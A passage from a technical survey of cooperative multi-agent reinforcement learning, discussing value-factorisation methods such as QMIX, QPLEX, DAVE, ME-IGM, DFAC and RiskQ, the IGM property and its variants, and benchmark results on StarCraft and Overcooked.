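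QPLEX also ranked A first for both agents in both games, and it valued (A, A) at 12.0 and 12.1. The agents therefore earned as much as those with accurate tables. QPLEX satisfied IGM, which requires only that the agents' choices match the highest joint value. But its success may depend on where training starts, because *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives examples in which QPLEX settles on a worse joint action and stays there.

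The same caution applies to the unconstrained method. *Beyond Monotonicity* reports that this method consistently found the best joint action in preliminary tests on one game, but the paper prints only one learned table per method for each game. Game A is also a little easier than the original penalty game. In Game A, an agent should play action A if its teammate does so with a probability above 1/3, which is exactly how often a random teammate plays it. In the original game, the threshold is higher, at 3/8.

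### Two additions for longer tasks

In a task with several steps, the learning target normally uses the value of the best next joint action. Without IGM, the agents' greedy actions may not give that value. In the first example above, they lead to (B, B) and a value of 0, although the best joint action is worth 12. *Beyond Monotonicity* therefore uses the next joint action a′ that the agents actually took:

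target = r + γ Q(h′, a′)

This is called a SARSA-style target. It needs no search, but it estimates how well the agents did while exploring rather than how well they could do. Suppose a team has learned to play (A, A) in Game A and explores with an epsilon of 0.1. Both agents play A about 87% of the time, and exactly one does about 12% of the time, so their average reward is about 9.0 instead of 12. If the team first had to choose between Game A and a guaranteed reward of 10, training on these targets would teach it to prefer the guaranteed reward until exploration fell further.

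The recorded actions may also come from older policies. Reweighting the data can correct for this, but *Beyond Monotonicity* omits the correction, citing earlier evidence that it often makes this kind of learning worse. To spread rewards over longer periods, the method averages targets that include one, two, three or more observed rewards before relying on an estimate.

The second addition is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network predicts poorly for states that were rare in its training, so the algorithm adds the prediction error, multiplied by a coefficient β, to the reward. The coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 100,000 steps. The bonus rewards new states rather than new joint actions, so it helps with coordination only if a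 better joint action leads to an unfamiliar state.

### Results in StarCraft and football

With both additions, the unconstrained method did better than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three tasks in a football simulator. Each result is an average over five runs. In football, the unconstrained method improved more slowly at first and then sharply. *Beyond Monotonicity* attributes the sharp improvement to an escape from unstable solutions. But the perfect fits in its theorem are not unstable, and the reward curves alone are not enough to identify the cause.

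Removing the constraint without the other changes gave very poor results on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the harder StarCraft maps. The paper concludes that the monotonicity constraint "is indeed beneficial in most cases". Extending the exploration period from 50,000 to 500,000 steps brought no improvement. Neither the SARSA-style targets nor the novelty bonus consistently helped ordinary QMIX, and the bonus tended to slow it down. The gains therefore seem to come from combining the changes, but these comparisons do not show how much each addition contributes without the constraint.

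The method had no advantage on two other maps. On 5m_vs_6m it learned more slowly than QMIX and ended at a similar level. On MMM2 it was again slightly slower, and every method except QTRAN followed a similar curve. The paper presents these comparisons and the ones above in the appendix, which the conference version omits.

QMIX's results on these maps also depend heavily on tuning. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) kept the constraint but changed the optimiser, network size, exploration schedule and other settings. QMIX's best median win rate rose from 0% to 100% on the corridor map and from 3% to 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. These are two of the three maps on which *Beyond Monotonicity* reports an advantage. A lead over QMIX there can reflect the training settings as well as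 the mixing function.

Other tests of similar changes have given mixed results. *NQMIX* (2021) gives QMIX a separate network for choosing actions. A version that kept QMIX's mixing network but allowed negative weights learned faster than QMIX on one StarCraft map and did worse on another. In work on high-order interactions, Xu and colleagues relaxed the IGM constraint on a mixing function built from continued fractions, and the results on three StarCraft maps were similar or slightly better.

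### Searching for good joint actions during training

If the utilities do not have to rank the right actions first, a separate network can learn which actions to take. *Dual Self-Awareness Value Decomposition Framework without IGM for Cooperative MARL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, DAVE, which gives each agent a utility network and a policy network. The utilities feed an unrestricted mixing function and help estimate the joint value, but they do not choose actions. The policy network gives each action a probability based on the agent's local history.

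At each training step, DAVE samples M joint actions from the agents' policies and evaluates each with the joint value. It then trains each agent's policy to make that agent's part of the best sampled joint action more likely. For the learning target, it averages the values of M joint actions sampled at the next step. After training, each agent samples an action from its own policy, without search or communication.

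If agent i's policy gives its part of the best joint action a probability of p_i, the sample contains that joint action with probability

1 − (1 − p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_N)^M

The experiments normally use M = 100. In the penalty game, a search with random policies misses (A, A) less than once in 100,000 times. With ten agents and ten actions each, random policies would find a particular joint action only about once in 100 million searches. But if each agent already gives its part of that joint action a probability of 0.8, the search almost always finds it. The method cannot scan all the joint actions of a large team, so it has to improve the policies gradually.

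The computation grows in proportion to M, the number of sampled joint actions. In tests on three StarCraft maps, M = 1 failed on all three, as expected, because a single sampled joint action is automatically the best in its sample. M = 10 worked well, and larger samples brought diminishing gains.

A good joint action can also have a low estimated value early on, and the policies can stop sampling it before training corrects the estimate. DAVE therefore draws a second sample from reversed policies, which favour each agent's least likely actions. Another network is trained to reconstruct the states and joint actions it has seen, so the joint action in this sample with the highest reconstruction error is treated as the least familiar. Training also makes that joint action more likely, with a weight that falls to zero.

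Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested DAVE on the penalty game and on two harder versions, in which the reward for (B, B) and (C, C) is 6 or 7.5 instead of 0. The algorithms had only 400 interactions to learn from, with every joint action appearing equally often. DAVE found the best joint action in all three versions. Having separate policies was not enough by itself. In the original penalty game, MAPPO and MADDPG, which train policies with the help of a central value function, found (A, A) in 0% and 20% of 100 runs, respectively, although each run lasted 10,000 episodes.

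On StarCraft maps, DAVE did better than the other methods in several hard battles but was not the best in the easy ones. On 6h_vs_8z, it was the only method with a median win rate above zero. That result again depends on the settings, since Hu, Harding and colleagues had already brought QMIX to a 93% win rate on that map. In a newer version of the benchmark with random starting positions and unit types, adding DAVE to QMIX or QPLEX improved results in most scenarios.

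The same experiments included a version of QMIX with the constraint removed and no policy networks. It failed on almost all the original StarCraft maps, most of the newer ones, and every task with simulated robots in which each joint is a separate agent. DAVE did better than ordinary QMIX in most of the robot tasks, including one with 17 agents and about 2 × 10^25 joint actions. One hundred samples cannot cover that many joint actions, so DAVE's success there must come from gradual improvement.

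*ConcaveQ* (Li et al., 2024) also searches for joint actions during training and uses the results to train local policies. Its mixing function is concave, so the joint value can rise and then fall as a utility increases. The search uses this shape to improve the joint action step by step.

Agents trained without IGM are still limited by their local information. In the coin game with a safe option worth 0.9, DAVE's search would pick the matching pair every time if its joint value were accurate. Agent 1 would then learn to guess, as it does under Hong and colleagues' imitation method, and the team would earn 1/2 instead of 0.9.

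### Learning averages instead of a decomposition

*Decentralized Asymmetric DQN* (Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by also dropping the mixing function. It trains a central value U(h, s, a), which estimates the future reward if the team takes joint action a and then follows its current greedy policies. It also trains each agent's own score to predict the same targets from that agent's local history and action. With exact training, the score becomes the average of U over everything the agent cannot see, including its teammates' actions, so it estimates future reward, unlike the utilities in QMIX or QPLEX.

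In the coin game, agent 1's score for "safe" is 0.9 if agent 2 also chooses it, while heads and tails each average at most 1/2. But averaging over teammates' actions brings back the problem from the penalty game, where agent 1's score for A is low if agent 2 usually plays B, even when U is accurate for every joint action.

Bhati and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version that evaluates the team's policies exactly and then updates one agent at a time. For tasks with finitely many states, actions, observations and steps, this version reaches a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone. In the penalty game, both (A, A) and (B, B) meet this condition. The practical algorithm trains all the networks together, so even this weak guarantee may not hold.

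In tests with five runs per method, the algorithm matched or beat independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on all five layouts of a cooperative cooking game. Its advantage was clearest where agents had to share narrow paths or pass ingredients to each other. On the hardest layout, agents learned to pass ingredients across a counter in some runs, but in others they only learned to walk around it. The algorithm was competitive on most maps in a reimplementation of the StarCraft benchmark, but did worse than the methods with mixing functions when unit types and starting positions were random. Bhati and colleagues suggest that each agent's score then has to average over too many different situations. Fixing the unit types or the starting positions improved the results, although that could make the task easier for any method.

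## What replaces the property when agents act randomly or weigh risk?

The IGM property concerns only the joint action with the highest average return, where the return is the discounted sum of future rewards. That is enough for agents that always take their greedy actions and want the highest average return. If agents choose at random, their scores also determine how often they play each of the other joint actions. If a team wants to avoid rare disasters, the joint action with the highest average return may be the wrong choice.

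### Random policies and sums

One way to train random policies is to reward randomness itself. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a team maximises its expected reward plus α times the entropy of its policy. Entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus encourages exploration, and the positive number α, called the temperature, sets its size. At each joint history, the best joint policy is the softmax of the joint value:

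π(a | h) = e^(Q(h, a)/α) / Σ_a′ e^(Q(h, a′)/α)

This is the smooth exploration rule described earlier, applied to joint actions, with α in place of τ. Here the joint value also includes future entropy bonuses.

Separate agents sample their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' own probabilities. If the joint value is a sum of utilities, as in VDN, this product equals the joint softmax, because

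e^((Q_1 + Q_2)/α) = e^(Q_1/α) × e^(Q_2/α)

and the denominator splits in the same way. Each agent can therefore sample from the softmax of its own utility, and together they follow the best joint policy.

A curved monotone function breaks this equality. Take the earlier game that pays 1 for (B, B) and 0 otherwise, with utilities of 0 for A and 1 for B. The function max(0, q_1 + q_2 − 1) reproduces the payoffs and satisfies IGM. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are:

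| Joint action | Joint value | Joint softmax | Product of the agents' softmaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B, B) | 1 | 0.475 | 0.534 |
| (A, B) or (B, A), each | 0 | 0.175 | 0.197 |
| (A, A) | 0 | 0.175 | 0.072 |

When two agents choose independently, the probability of (A, A) times that of (B, B) always equals the probability of (A, B) times that of (B, A). For a softmax over joint actions, this requires Q(h, (A, A)) + Q(h, (B, B)) to equal Q(h, (A, B)) + Q(h, (B, A)), which holds only if the joint value is a sum of one term per agent. If it is not, no choice of individual utilities lets the agents reproduce the softmax.

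Both agents still prefer B in this game, so the mismatch does little harm. In the penalty game, it can reverse the agents' ranking of actions. At a temperature of 8, the joint softmax makes (A, A) the most likely joint action, with a probability of 36%. But if both agents sample independently and each maximises expected reward plus entropy given the other's policy, the only stable outcome has each playing A about 20% of the time and B and C about 40% each. They play (A, A) only 4% of the time. If they later switch to their most likely actions, they choose B or C and earn 0. This is relative overgeneralisation again, with the temperature in place of epsilon.

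### The condition behind FOP

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FOP*, developed a method that learns separate random policies with the help of a decomposed joint value. It relies on a condition called Individual-Global-Optimal (IGO), which requires the optimal joint policy to be a product of individual policies:

π(a | h) = π_1(a_1 | h_1) × ... × π_N(a_N | h_N)

Wang, Ye and Lu (2022), in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, spell out what this implies for the joint value. If each agent's policy is a softmax of its utility with its own temperature α_i, then

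Q(h, a) = Σ_i (α/α_i) [Q_i(h_i, a_i) − V_i(h_i)] + V(h)

The terms V_i and V normalise the policies and do not depend on the actions. IGO therefore requires the joint value to equal a weighted sum of utilities plus a correction. This resembles QTRAN's corrected sum, but in IGO the equality must hold at every joint action. The penalty game fails this condition at every temperature, even though it has utilities that satisfy IGM.

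Zhang and colleagues state that FOP's policies converge to the global optimum, but Wang and colleagues point out that the proof assumes that IGO holds. To show what can happen when it doesn't, they had two agents steer a point towards any of four equally good goals. The point moved only when both agents chose the same direction. A central controller learned to reach all four goals, but FOP failed to learn a useful policy.

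The film game has the same structure. Its joint softmax gives the two matching pairs equal probability and, at a low temperature, almost never picks a mismatch. If each agent independently chooses a film at random, they mismatch half the time. They can avoid this only by always choosing the same film, which removes the variety that the entropy bonus rewards.

To remedy this, Wang and colleagues have the agents choose in order during training, so that each sees the earlier choices. This can produce any joint policy. Their method also trains independent policies for use after training, and they prove that some independent policy always earns the same expected reward as the ordered one. The proof treats each agent's history as the full state, and the result fails without that assumption. For example, if the agent that sees the coin in the coin game chooses first and the other copies it, they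 earn 1 every time, while independent agents earn at most 1/2 on average.

### Keeping the policy in the same order as the utilities

When a method trains policies separately from utilities, the policies can favour actions that the utilities rank lower, even when the utilities satisfy IGM. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ME-IGM*, measured this in FOP on a StarCraft task. Over five runs, the joint actions the policies chose had clearly lower learned values than the best available joint action.

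The problem is starker in the penalty game. In their test, FOP learned all nine payoffs correctly, but the agents still preferred the wrong actions, choosing B and C with probability about 0.40 each and A with probability 0.21. These probabilities are close to the stable outcome calculated above for a temperature of 8.

ME-IGM computes each agent's policy directly from its utilities. A small network T_i first transforms agent i's utilities. It has the same form as QMIX's mixing network, including the non-negative weights, but takes one utility at a time. It can turn utilities of 3, 2 and 1 into 10, 1 and 0, but it cannot move the second action ahead of the first. The agent then samples an action from the softmax of the transformed utilities.

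The transformation makes the product of the agents' policies resemble the joint softmax as closely as possible. Training minimises

[ T_1(Q_1) + ... + T_N(Q_N) − Q(h, a) ]²

at the joint actions that the agents take. The joint value itself comes from any method that satisfies IGM, such as QMIX or QPLEX. The transformation's weights depend on the true state, which is available only in training. After training, each agent simply takes its greedy action, so the random policies serve only to collect data.

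The abstract of an early version of *ME-IGM* (2024) announced a proof that the method converges to an optimal solution. The theorem in the 2026 version is weaker. If the agents could follow the joint softmax exactly, no policy update would lower the joint value. With the transformed sum in its place, an update can lower the value by up to

γ/(1 − γ) × E[ C √(2D) ]

where E averages over the next state, C is the largest gap there between the transformed sum and the joint value, and D measures how much the policy changed. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 1 and D = 0.02, the bound is 1.8. It vanishes when the joint value is a sum.

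### What ME-IGM's results support

In the penalty game, the QMIX version of ME-IGM learned to play A with probability almost 1. It correctly estimated the value of (A, A) as 8, but it estimated values between −28 and −32 for the four joint actions that don't include A, whose actual reward is 0.

Each of these values is an exact sum of one term per agent. The values are also close to what VDN would learn if its team already played (A, A) nearly all the time. The agents therefore succeeded because training settled on the better of two stable points. Order preservation cannot explain this, since ordinary QMIX also keeps its choices consistent with its joint value, yet it settled on (B, B) in the same test. The difference must come from the data that the agents collected during training.

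Chen and colleagues also tested ME-IGM on 15 scenarios from SMACv2, the newer version of the StarCraft benchmark. ME-IGM's QMIX version won 50% of battles on average, compared with 43% for QMIX and 12% for FOP. They write that ME-IGM beat the baselines in every scenario. But in one, with ten Zerg units on each side, independent agents trained with a policy-gradient method won 49.4% of battles, and the better version of ME-IGM won 49.1%.

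The QMIX figures in that comparison come from another paper. In the three battles with five units a side, ME-IGM led those figures by about 10 percentage points on average. When Chen and colleagues trained QMIX themselves on the same battles, the lead was 5 points. They also tested two variants of their method:

| Army | QMIX | Softmax of the raw utilities | ME-IGM | Unrestricted transformation |
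|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 68% | 73% | 74% | 58% |
| Terran | 68% | 67% | 70% | 61% |
| Zerg | 41% | 40% | 48% | 41% |

The unrestricted transformation can change the order of the actions, and it did worse than ME-IGM in all three battles, which is the best evidence that order matters. The variant in the second column takes a softmax of the raw utilities, which ranks the actions exactly as the utilities do, so the mismatch between policies and utilities that the paper blames for its lower win rates cannot arise. It also trailed ME-IGM by one point for Protoss and three for Terran, both within the spread between runs.

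### Learning the whole distribution of returns

The joint value is an average return, so joint actions with very different possible returns can have the same value. A joint action that always earns 5 has the same value as one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probabilities of the different returns. Even if agents choose actions by their average return, predicting the whole distribution gives their networks more to learn from.

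An early method of this kind, by Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *QR-MIX*, makes only the joint return random. Write Z(h, a) for that return. Each agent keeps an ordinary utility, and the condition becomes

argmax_a E[Z(h, a)] = ( argmax_a1 Q_1(h_1, a_1), ..., argmax_aN Q_N(h_N, a_N) )

where E stands for the average. QR-MIX does not restrict its mixing weights to enforce this. It adds a penalty whenever the average joint return falls as a utility rises.

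In the penalty game with a reward of 12 for (A, A), QR-MIX learned 11.9 for that joint action and ranked A first for both agents. A version with non-negative weights chose the wrong joint action. The soft penalty still left a violation of the property. When one agent plays B, the learned average rises from about −11.5 to −2.5 if the other switches from A to B, although B has the lower utility. The agents still chose correctly here, but the penalty does not guarantee consistent choices. On six StarCraft maps, QR-MIX matched or beat QMIX. Its median win rate was 91% on MMM2, against 69% for QMIX, and 27% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, against 1% for QMIX. With better tuning, ordinary QMIX later did far better than both of these results on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

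Sun, Lee and Lee (2021), in *DFAC Framework*, made the agents' utilities random as well. Each agent has a random quantity Z_i(h_i, a_i), and the distributional version of IGM requires agreement between averages:

argmax_a E[Z(h, a)] = ( argmax_a1 E[Z_1(h_1, a_1)], ..., argmax_aN E[Z_N(h_N, a_N)] )

The obvious construction puts the random utilities into a mixing function. This works when the function is a sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It can fail when the function is curved, even with one agent. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a safe action has a utility of 2, and a risky one has a utility of 0 or 3 with equal probability. The safe action has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. If the mixing function turns z into e^z, the averages become 7.39 for the safe action and 10.54 for the risky one. The order reverses even though the function is strictly increasing,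 because the exponential widens the gap between 2 and 3 far more than the gap between 0 and 2.

### Separating the mean from the shape

DFAC avoids the problem by splitting each random return into its mean and its deviation from the mean, which Sun and colleagues call its shape. The joint return is then

Z(h, a) = f(Q_1, ..., Q_N) + Φ(Z_1, ..., Z_N)

where Q_i is the mean of Z_i, the function f satisfies IGM, and Φ always averages zero. The mean of the joint return is therefore f(Q_1, ..., Q_N), whatever Φ does, and the agents' choices agree with it.

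In the example, the safe action keeps its joint return of 7.39. The risky action now has a mean of e^1.5, or 4.48. If its shape is the utility minus 1.5, its joint return is either 2.98 or 5.98, and the safe action again has the higher average.

DFAC uses quantiles to combine the shapes with little computation. The quantile at level ω is the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least ω, so the quantile at 0.5 is the median. DFAC adds the agents' deviations at the same level ω, which amounts to assuming that all agents are lucky or unlucky together. If two agents each contribute 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent luck gives totals of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Adding quantiles gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both distributions have the correct mean, and Sun and colleagues accept a rough shape because the agents do not use it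 to choose actions.

They compared VDN and QMIX with their DFAC versions, DDN and DMIX, on five of the hardest StarCraft maps. The median win rates over five runs were:

| Map | VDN | DDN | QMIX | DMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 84% | 13% | 49% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 89% | 94% | 67% | 91% |
| MMM2 | 89% | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 63% | 91% | 85% | 85% |
| corridor | 85% | 95% | 38% | 90% |

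Learning distributions also helped independent learners, which have no mixing function, on four of the five maps. At least part of the gain therefore comes from better estimates, regardless of how a method splits the joint return.

### When the team weighs risk

A joint action with a high average return can still carry a small chance of a large loss. Suppose one joint action returns 10 with a probability of 95% and −100 otherwise, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but a cautious team may prefer the second. Such a team can maximise a risk measure, a number that summarises the distribution of returns according to the team's attitude to risk. Examples include a low quantile and the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 10%, the conditional value at risk is −45 for the first joint action, since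 half of those outcomes are −100 and half are 10, and 4 for the second.

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, adapted IGM to any risk measure ψ:

argmax_a ψ[Z(h, a)] = ( argmax_a1 ψ[Z_1(h_1, a_1)], ..., argmax_aN ψ[Z_N(h_N, a_N)] )

If ψ is the average, this is DFAC's condition. If the returns are also certain, it reduces to the original property.

Adding random utilities no longer guarantees agreement. Shen and colleagues give an example with two agents that each maximise the median. Action A contributes 0.25 or 1 with equal probability, and B contributes 0 or 100. By the definition above, the median is 0.25 for A and 0 for B, so both agents choose A. If their luck is independent, the medians of the totals are:

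| Joint action | Possible totals | Median |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.5, 1.25, 2 | 1.25 |
| (A, B) or (B, A) | 0.25, 1, 100.25, 101 | 1 |
| (B, B) | 0, 100, 200 | 100 |

The best joint action is (B, B), because at least one of two independent gambles succeeds three quarters of the time. Shen and colleagues describe the two agents' random utilities as equal, but their figures are correct only if the utilities are independent. If both gambles always had the same outcome, (B, B) would return 0 or 200 with a median of 0, and the agents would be right to choose (A, A).

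DFAC does not guarantee agreement either, because it preserves only the order of the means. In the earlier example, an agent that ranks actions by their best possible outcome prefers the risky action, whose utility can reach 3, to the safe one, whose utility is 2. But in DFAC's joint return, the safe action ranks higher by the same criterion, because it gives 7.39 and the risky one reaches at most 5.98.

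### RiskQ's construction

RiskQ builds the joint distribution from quantiles. If θ_i(ω) is the quantile of agent i's utility at level ω, the quantile of the joint return is

θ(ω) = k_1 θ_1(ω) + ... + k_N θ_N(ω)

with weights k_i that are never negative. For a team that maximises one particular quantile, agreement follows immediately: the joint quantile is a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles, so each agent maximises its own term.

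The same argument covers conditional value at risk and other measures that average the quantiles with fixed weights. An average of sums is the sum of the averages, so the joint risk measure is again

ψ[Z] = k_1 ψ[Z_1] + ... + k_N ψ[Z_N]

The argument requires weights k_i that do not change with the agents' actions or with ω.

In the median example with weights of 1, RiskQ gives (A, A) a median of 0.5 and (B, B) a median of 0. The agents' choices now agree with the joint distribution, but only because the model treats their randomness as shared. If their randomness is independent, RiskQ cannot represent the true medians. A sum could match them only if the medians of (A, A) and (B, B) had the same total as those of the two mixed joint actions, but the totals are 101.25 and 2, respectively. When returns are certain, all quantiles of a return are equal, so RiskQ becomes a weighted sum of utilities,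 which cannot fit the penalty game.

Shen and colleagues also tried combining the quantiles at each level with a monotone function. This preserves agreement for a single quantile but not for averages of quantiles. Suppose the function adds the cubes of two agents' quantiles, and each agent can choose a guaranteed 3 or an equal chance of 0 and 5. Each agent's average is higher with the guaranteed 3 than with the gamble, which averages 2.5, but the joint average is 54 if both choose the guaranteed 3 and 125 if both gamble. The monotone variant and two others with fewer limits on what they can represent did worse than RiskQ on the two StarCraft maps tested.

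### Evidence from risky tasks

In one test, two agents crossed a grid to a shared goal next to a cliff. Each step reduced the reward by 1, and a fall reduced it by 100 and ended the episode. RiskQ earned the most reward on both grids tested, ahead of two earlier risk-sensitive methods, RMIX and DRIMA. In a task where one car follows another and high speed can cause a crash, RiskQ again earned the most reward and was the fastest to learn to avoid crashes.

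Shen and colleagues tested whether the agents need a common risk measure by making about half of them act on a different one. Performance fell sharply in the cliff task and in StarCraft. The experiment shows that mixed attitudes to risk hurt a team trained for a single attitude, but it also changes half the agents' objective, so it does not isolate the effect of violating the property.

In tasks with many steps, RiskQ's learning target uses the next joint action that scores best on the risk measure, and repeating this update is not guaranteed to bring the estimates closer to a fixed answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the update inherits this weakness from single-agent methods. They tried a modified update for which the best policy under conditional value at risk is a fixed point, but RiskQ performed poorly with it.

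## Do richer function classes perform better in practice?

Methods that can represent more joint value functions than VDN and QMIX usually earn more reward on tasks designed to penalize miscoordination. Their lead is smaller and less consistent on standard benchmarks, where changing the training settings can affect results as much as changing the function class.

### Tasks that punish miscoordination

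Son and colleagues tested QTRAN on the predator-prey task with two predators and one prey on a 5-by-5 grid, and with four predators and two prey on a 7-by-7 grid. A joint catch again gives a reward of 1, and a lone catch gives a penalty of P.

The effect of P can be seen in a simplified encounter where two predators near a prey each either close in or stay away. Closing in is the better choice only if the other predator does so with probability above P/(1 + 2P). This threshold is 1/4 for a penalty of 0.5, 1/3 for 1.0 and 3/8 for 1.5. A penalty of 1.5 makes the encounter as hard as the penalty game, whose payoffs of 8 and −12 are in the same ratio as the reward and penalty here.

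| Penalty | Two predators | Four predators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All methods learn to catch prey, QTRAN fastest | All methods learn to catch prey |
| 1.0 | QTRAN catches prey; VDN and QMIX mostly try to avoid penalties | Both versions of QTRAN reach positive rewards; VDN and QMIX run away from the prey |
| 1.5 | QTRAN catches prey; VDN and QMIX mostly try to avoid penalties | QTRAN-alt keeps improving; basic QTRAN never earns a positive reward; VDN and QMIX run away |

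The gap between QTRAN and the two restricted methods grows with the penalty, as the theory predicts. But basic QTRAN also failed in the hardest setting, even after ten million training steps. Neither version of QTRAN forces the joint value to be additive or monotone, so the difference in their performance must come from how they learn.

The resource-sharing task has no penalty to vary. The ten agents' choices determine the total usage x. In the simple version, the reward is

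x e^(−(x − 8)²)

which peaks at a total of about 8. Raising one agent's level helps if the total is below the peak and hurts if it is above, so a monotone function cannot represent the reward exactly.

All the methods still found the peak when epsilon decreased during training, though QTRAN found it sooner. When the agents acted at random throughout, QTRAN learned much the same policy, but VDN and QMIX did far worse. Son and colleagues explain that near-greedy data lead the restricted methods to a nearby peak, which is also the best one in this version.

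A harder version adds a second peak at a total of about 5. This peak is wider and so easier to find, but it is worth only about 5, compared with 8 for the original. VDN and QMIX earned less than in the simple version, and both QTRAN variants earned significantly more than either of them.

The QPLEX experiments also support the theory. Wang and colleagues trained neural networks with fully random exploration on the two-state example in which additive fits diverge. The estimates of VDN, QMIX and Qatten grew without limit, while those of QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX converged to the correct value.

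However, better exploration can sometimes make up for a restricted function. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues found that QMIX and QPLEX both failed in a predator-prey task with a penalty for lone captures. Wang and colleagues reran the task, lowering epsilon over one million steps instead of the 50,000 they used in StarCraft. Both methods then solved it, although QPLEX needed less data. QPLEX's original failure was therefore not caused by limits on what it could represent, and QMIX's restriction did not stop it from learning to catch the prey.

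### QPLEX in the original StarCraft benchmark

In the tasks above, the designers knew that a monotone function could not fit the rewards. In StarCraft battles, it is much harder to tell how far the true joint values are from being monotone, or whether the difference affects the agents' choices.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared QPLEX with six other methods on 17 StarCraft tasks, with six runs per method and two million steps of training. QPLEX's median win rate, averaged over the tasks, was at least 10 percentage points higher than any other method's. At its best point in training, QPLEX led on eight tasks. By the end it led on only five, because other methods had also reached nearly 100% on several easy tasks.

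QPLEX's lead was largest on 5s10z, where it exceeded 30 points. Each side in 5s10z has five ranged and ten melee units. The QPLEX team used its melee units as a line of defence, while the QMIX team left its ranged units to fight the enemy directly.

However, methods with richer function classes did not always rank higher. QTRAN did worst overall, even though it had solved the matrix games that QMIX could not. Wang and colleagues suggest that QTRAN's penalties leave the agents' greedy choices inconsistent with the joint value, so the agents collect poor training data. Weighted QMIX, which also learns an unrestricted joint value, did about as well as ordinary QMIX.

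Wang and colleagues also tested whether QPLEX performed better only because it had more parameters. A QMIX with about as many parameters still performed worse. Replacing QPLEX's attention module with a single ordinary layer made little difference, and giving the module more layers, which had helped in a matrix game, slightly slowed learning.

### How much depends on the training settings

The baselines in that comparison used the benchmark's standard settings. Hu, Harding and colleagues later changed details such as the optimiser and raised QMIX's best median win rate by at least 90 percentage points on two of the 17 tasks. Two gains of that size would raise the average over all 17 by about 11 points, roughly as much as QPLEX's lead.

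This makes the 2020 lead weak evidence about function classes. It does not show that QMIX is the better method, since QPLEX might also have gained from new settings and the two studies trained under different conditions. Hu, Harding and colleagues concluded that such details strongly affected the reported gains of methods that relax QMIX's constraint. They also argued that monotonicity can help agents learn from less data. A restricted function class leaves fewer possibilities to rule out, so it can be the better choice when its errors do not change the agents' decisions.

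Marchesini and colleagues found further support for this view on SMACLite, a faster re-creation of the StarCraft benchmark. After they tuned each method, QMIX was competitive with QPLEX.

### Newer tests on StarCraft and Overcooked

Baisero and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in 2025. They trained each method five times on each of nine SMACv2 scenarios, which combine three armies with teams of 5, 10 and 20. They ran VDN, QMIX and QPLEX with settings that other researchers had already tuned, and ran Q+FIX with the same settings without further tuning.

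QMIX often learned quickly at first, but in six of the nine scenarios it ended below the best methods. QPLEX did very well in four scenarios and fell behind in three. In the remaining two, with five Zerg or ten Terran units on each side, its training was unstable. In the Terran scenario, its average return dropped sharply after about nine million steps.

The three versions of Q+FIX (one built on VDN, one built on QMIX, and one with a separate weight for each agent) performed about equally well, and more steadily than QPLEX. They remained slightly ahead of QPLEX when Baisero and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the runs, which excludes QPLEX's collapses. Only the version built on VDN was significantly more likely than not to beat each of the other methods when one run of each was chosen at random.

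Parameter counts do not explain these results. For the Protoss army, the mixing networks had the following sizes:

| Mixing function | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| Enlarged QMIX | 166,000 | 341,000 | 767,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX built on VDN | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX built on QMIX | 54,000 | 180,000 | 743,000 |
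| Reduced Q+FIX built on QMIX | 29,000 | 83,000 | 290,000 |

The enlarged QMIX performed like ordinary QMIX, and the reduced Q+FIX performed like the full version. In the smallest battles, the reduced Q+FIX outperformed ordinary QMIX with fewer parameters. These results are good evidence that the form of the mixing function matters, and that QMIX did not simply need a larger network.

The ranking also depends on the measure, although Q+FIX came out ahead by both average return and win rate. By average return, QPLEX beat QMIX and QMIX beat VDN. By win rate, QPLEX came last, and VDN and QMIX were about equal. The rankings can differ because agents in StarCraft also earn reward for damaging and killing enemy units, so a team can collect a high return without winning. Baisero and colleagues emphasise returns because the methods are trained on them.

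These tests do not compare complete function classes with incomplete ones, because both QPLEX and Q+FIX used state-only weights.

That restriction should matter much less in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver meals, because each agent sees the equivalent of the full state. Baisero and colleagues trained each method 20 times on each of five kitchen layouts. A version of Q+FIX did best on every layout, and its lead over the baselines was statistically significant on four of them. The version built on QMIX did best on the three hardest layouts, although in StarCraft the version built on VDN was at least as good. The comparison did not include QPLEX.

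QMIX did worse than VDN on several kitchen layouts, even though it can represent every function that VDN can. Baisero and colleagues suggest that the agents can finish meals without coordinating closely, which may favour simpler methods. If so, a richer class helps only if training with it leads to better utilities, which apparently happened with Q+FIX on these layouts but not with QMIX.

### Separating expressiveness from other causes

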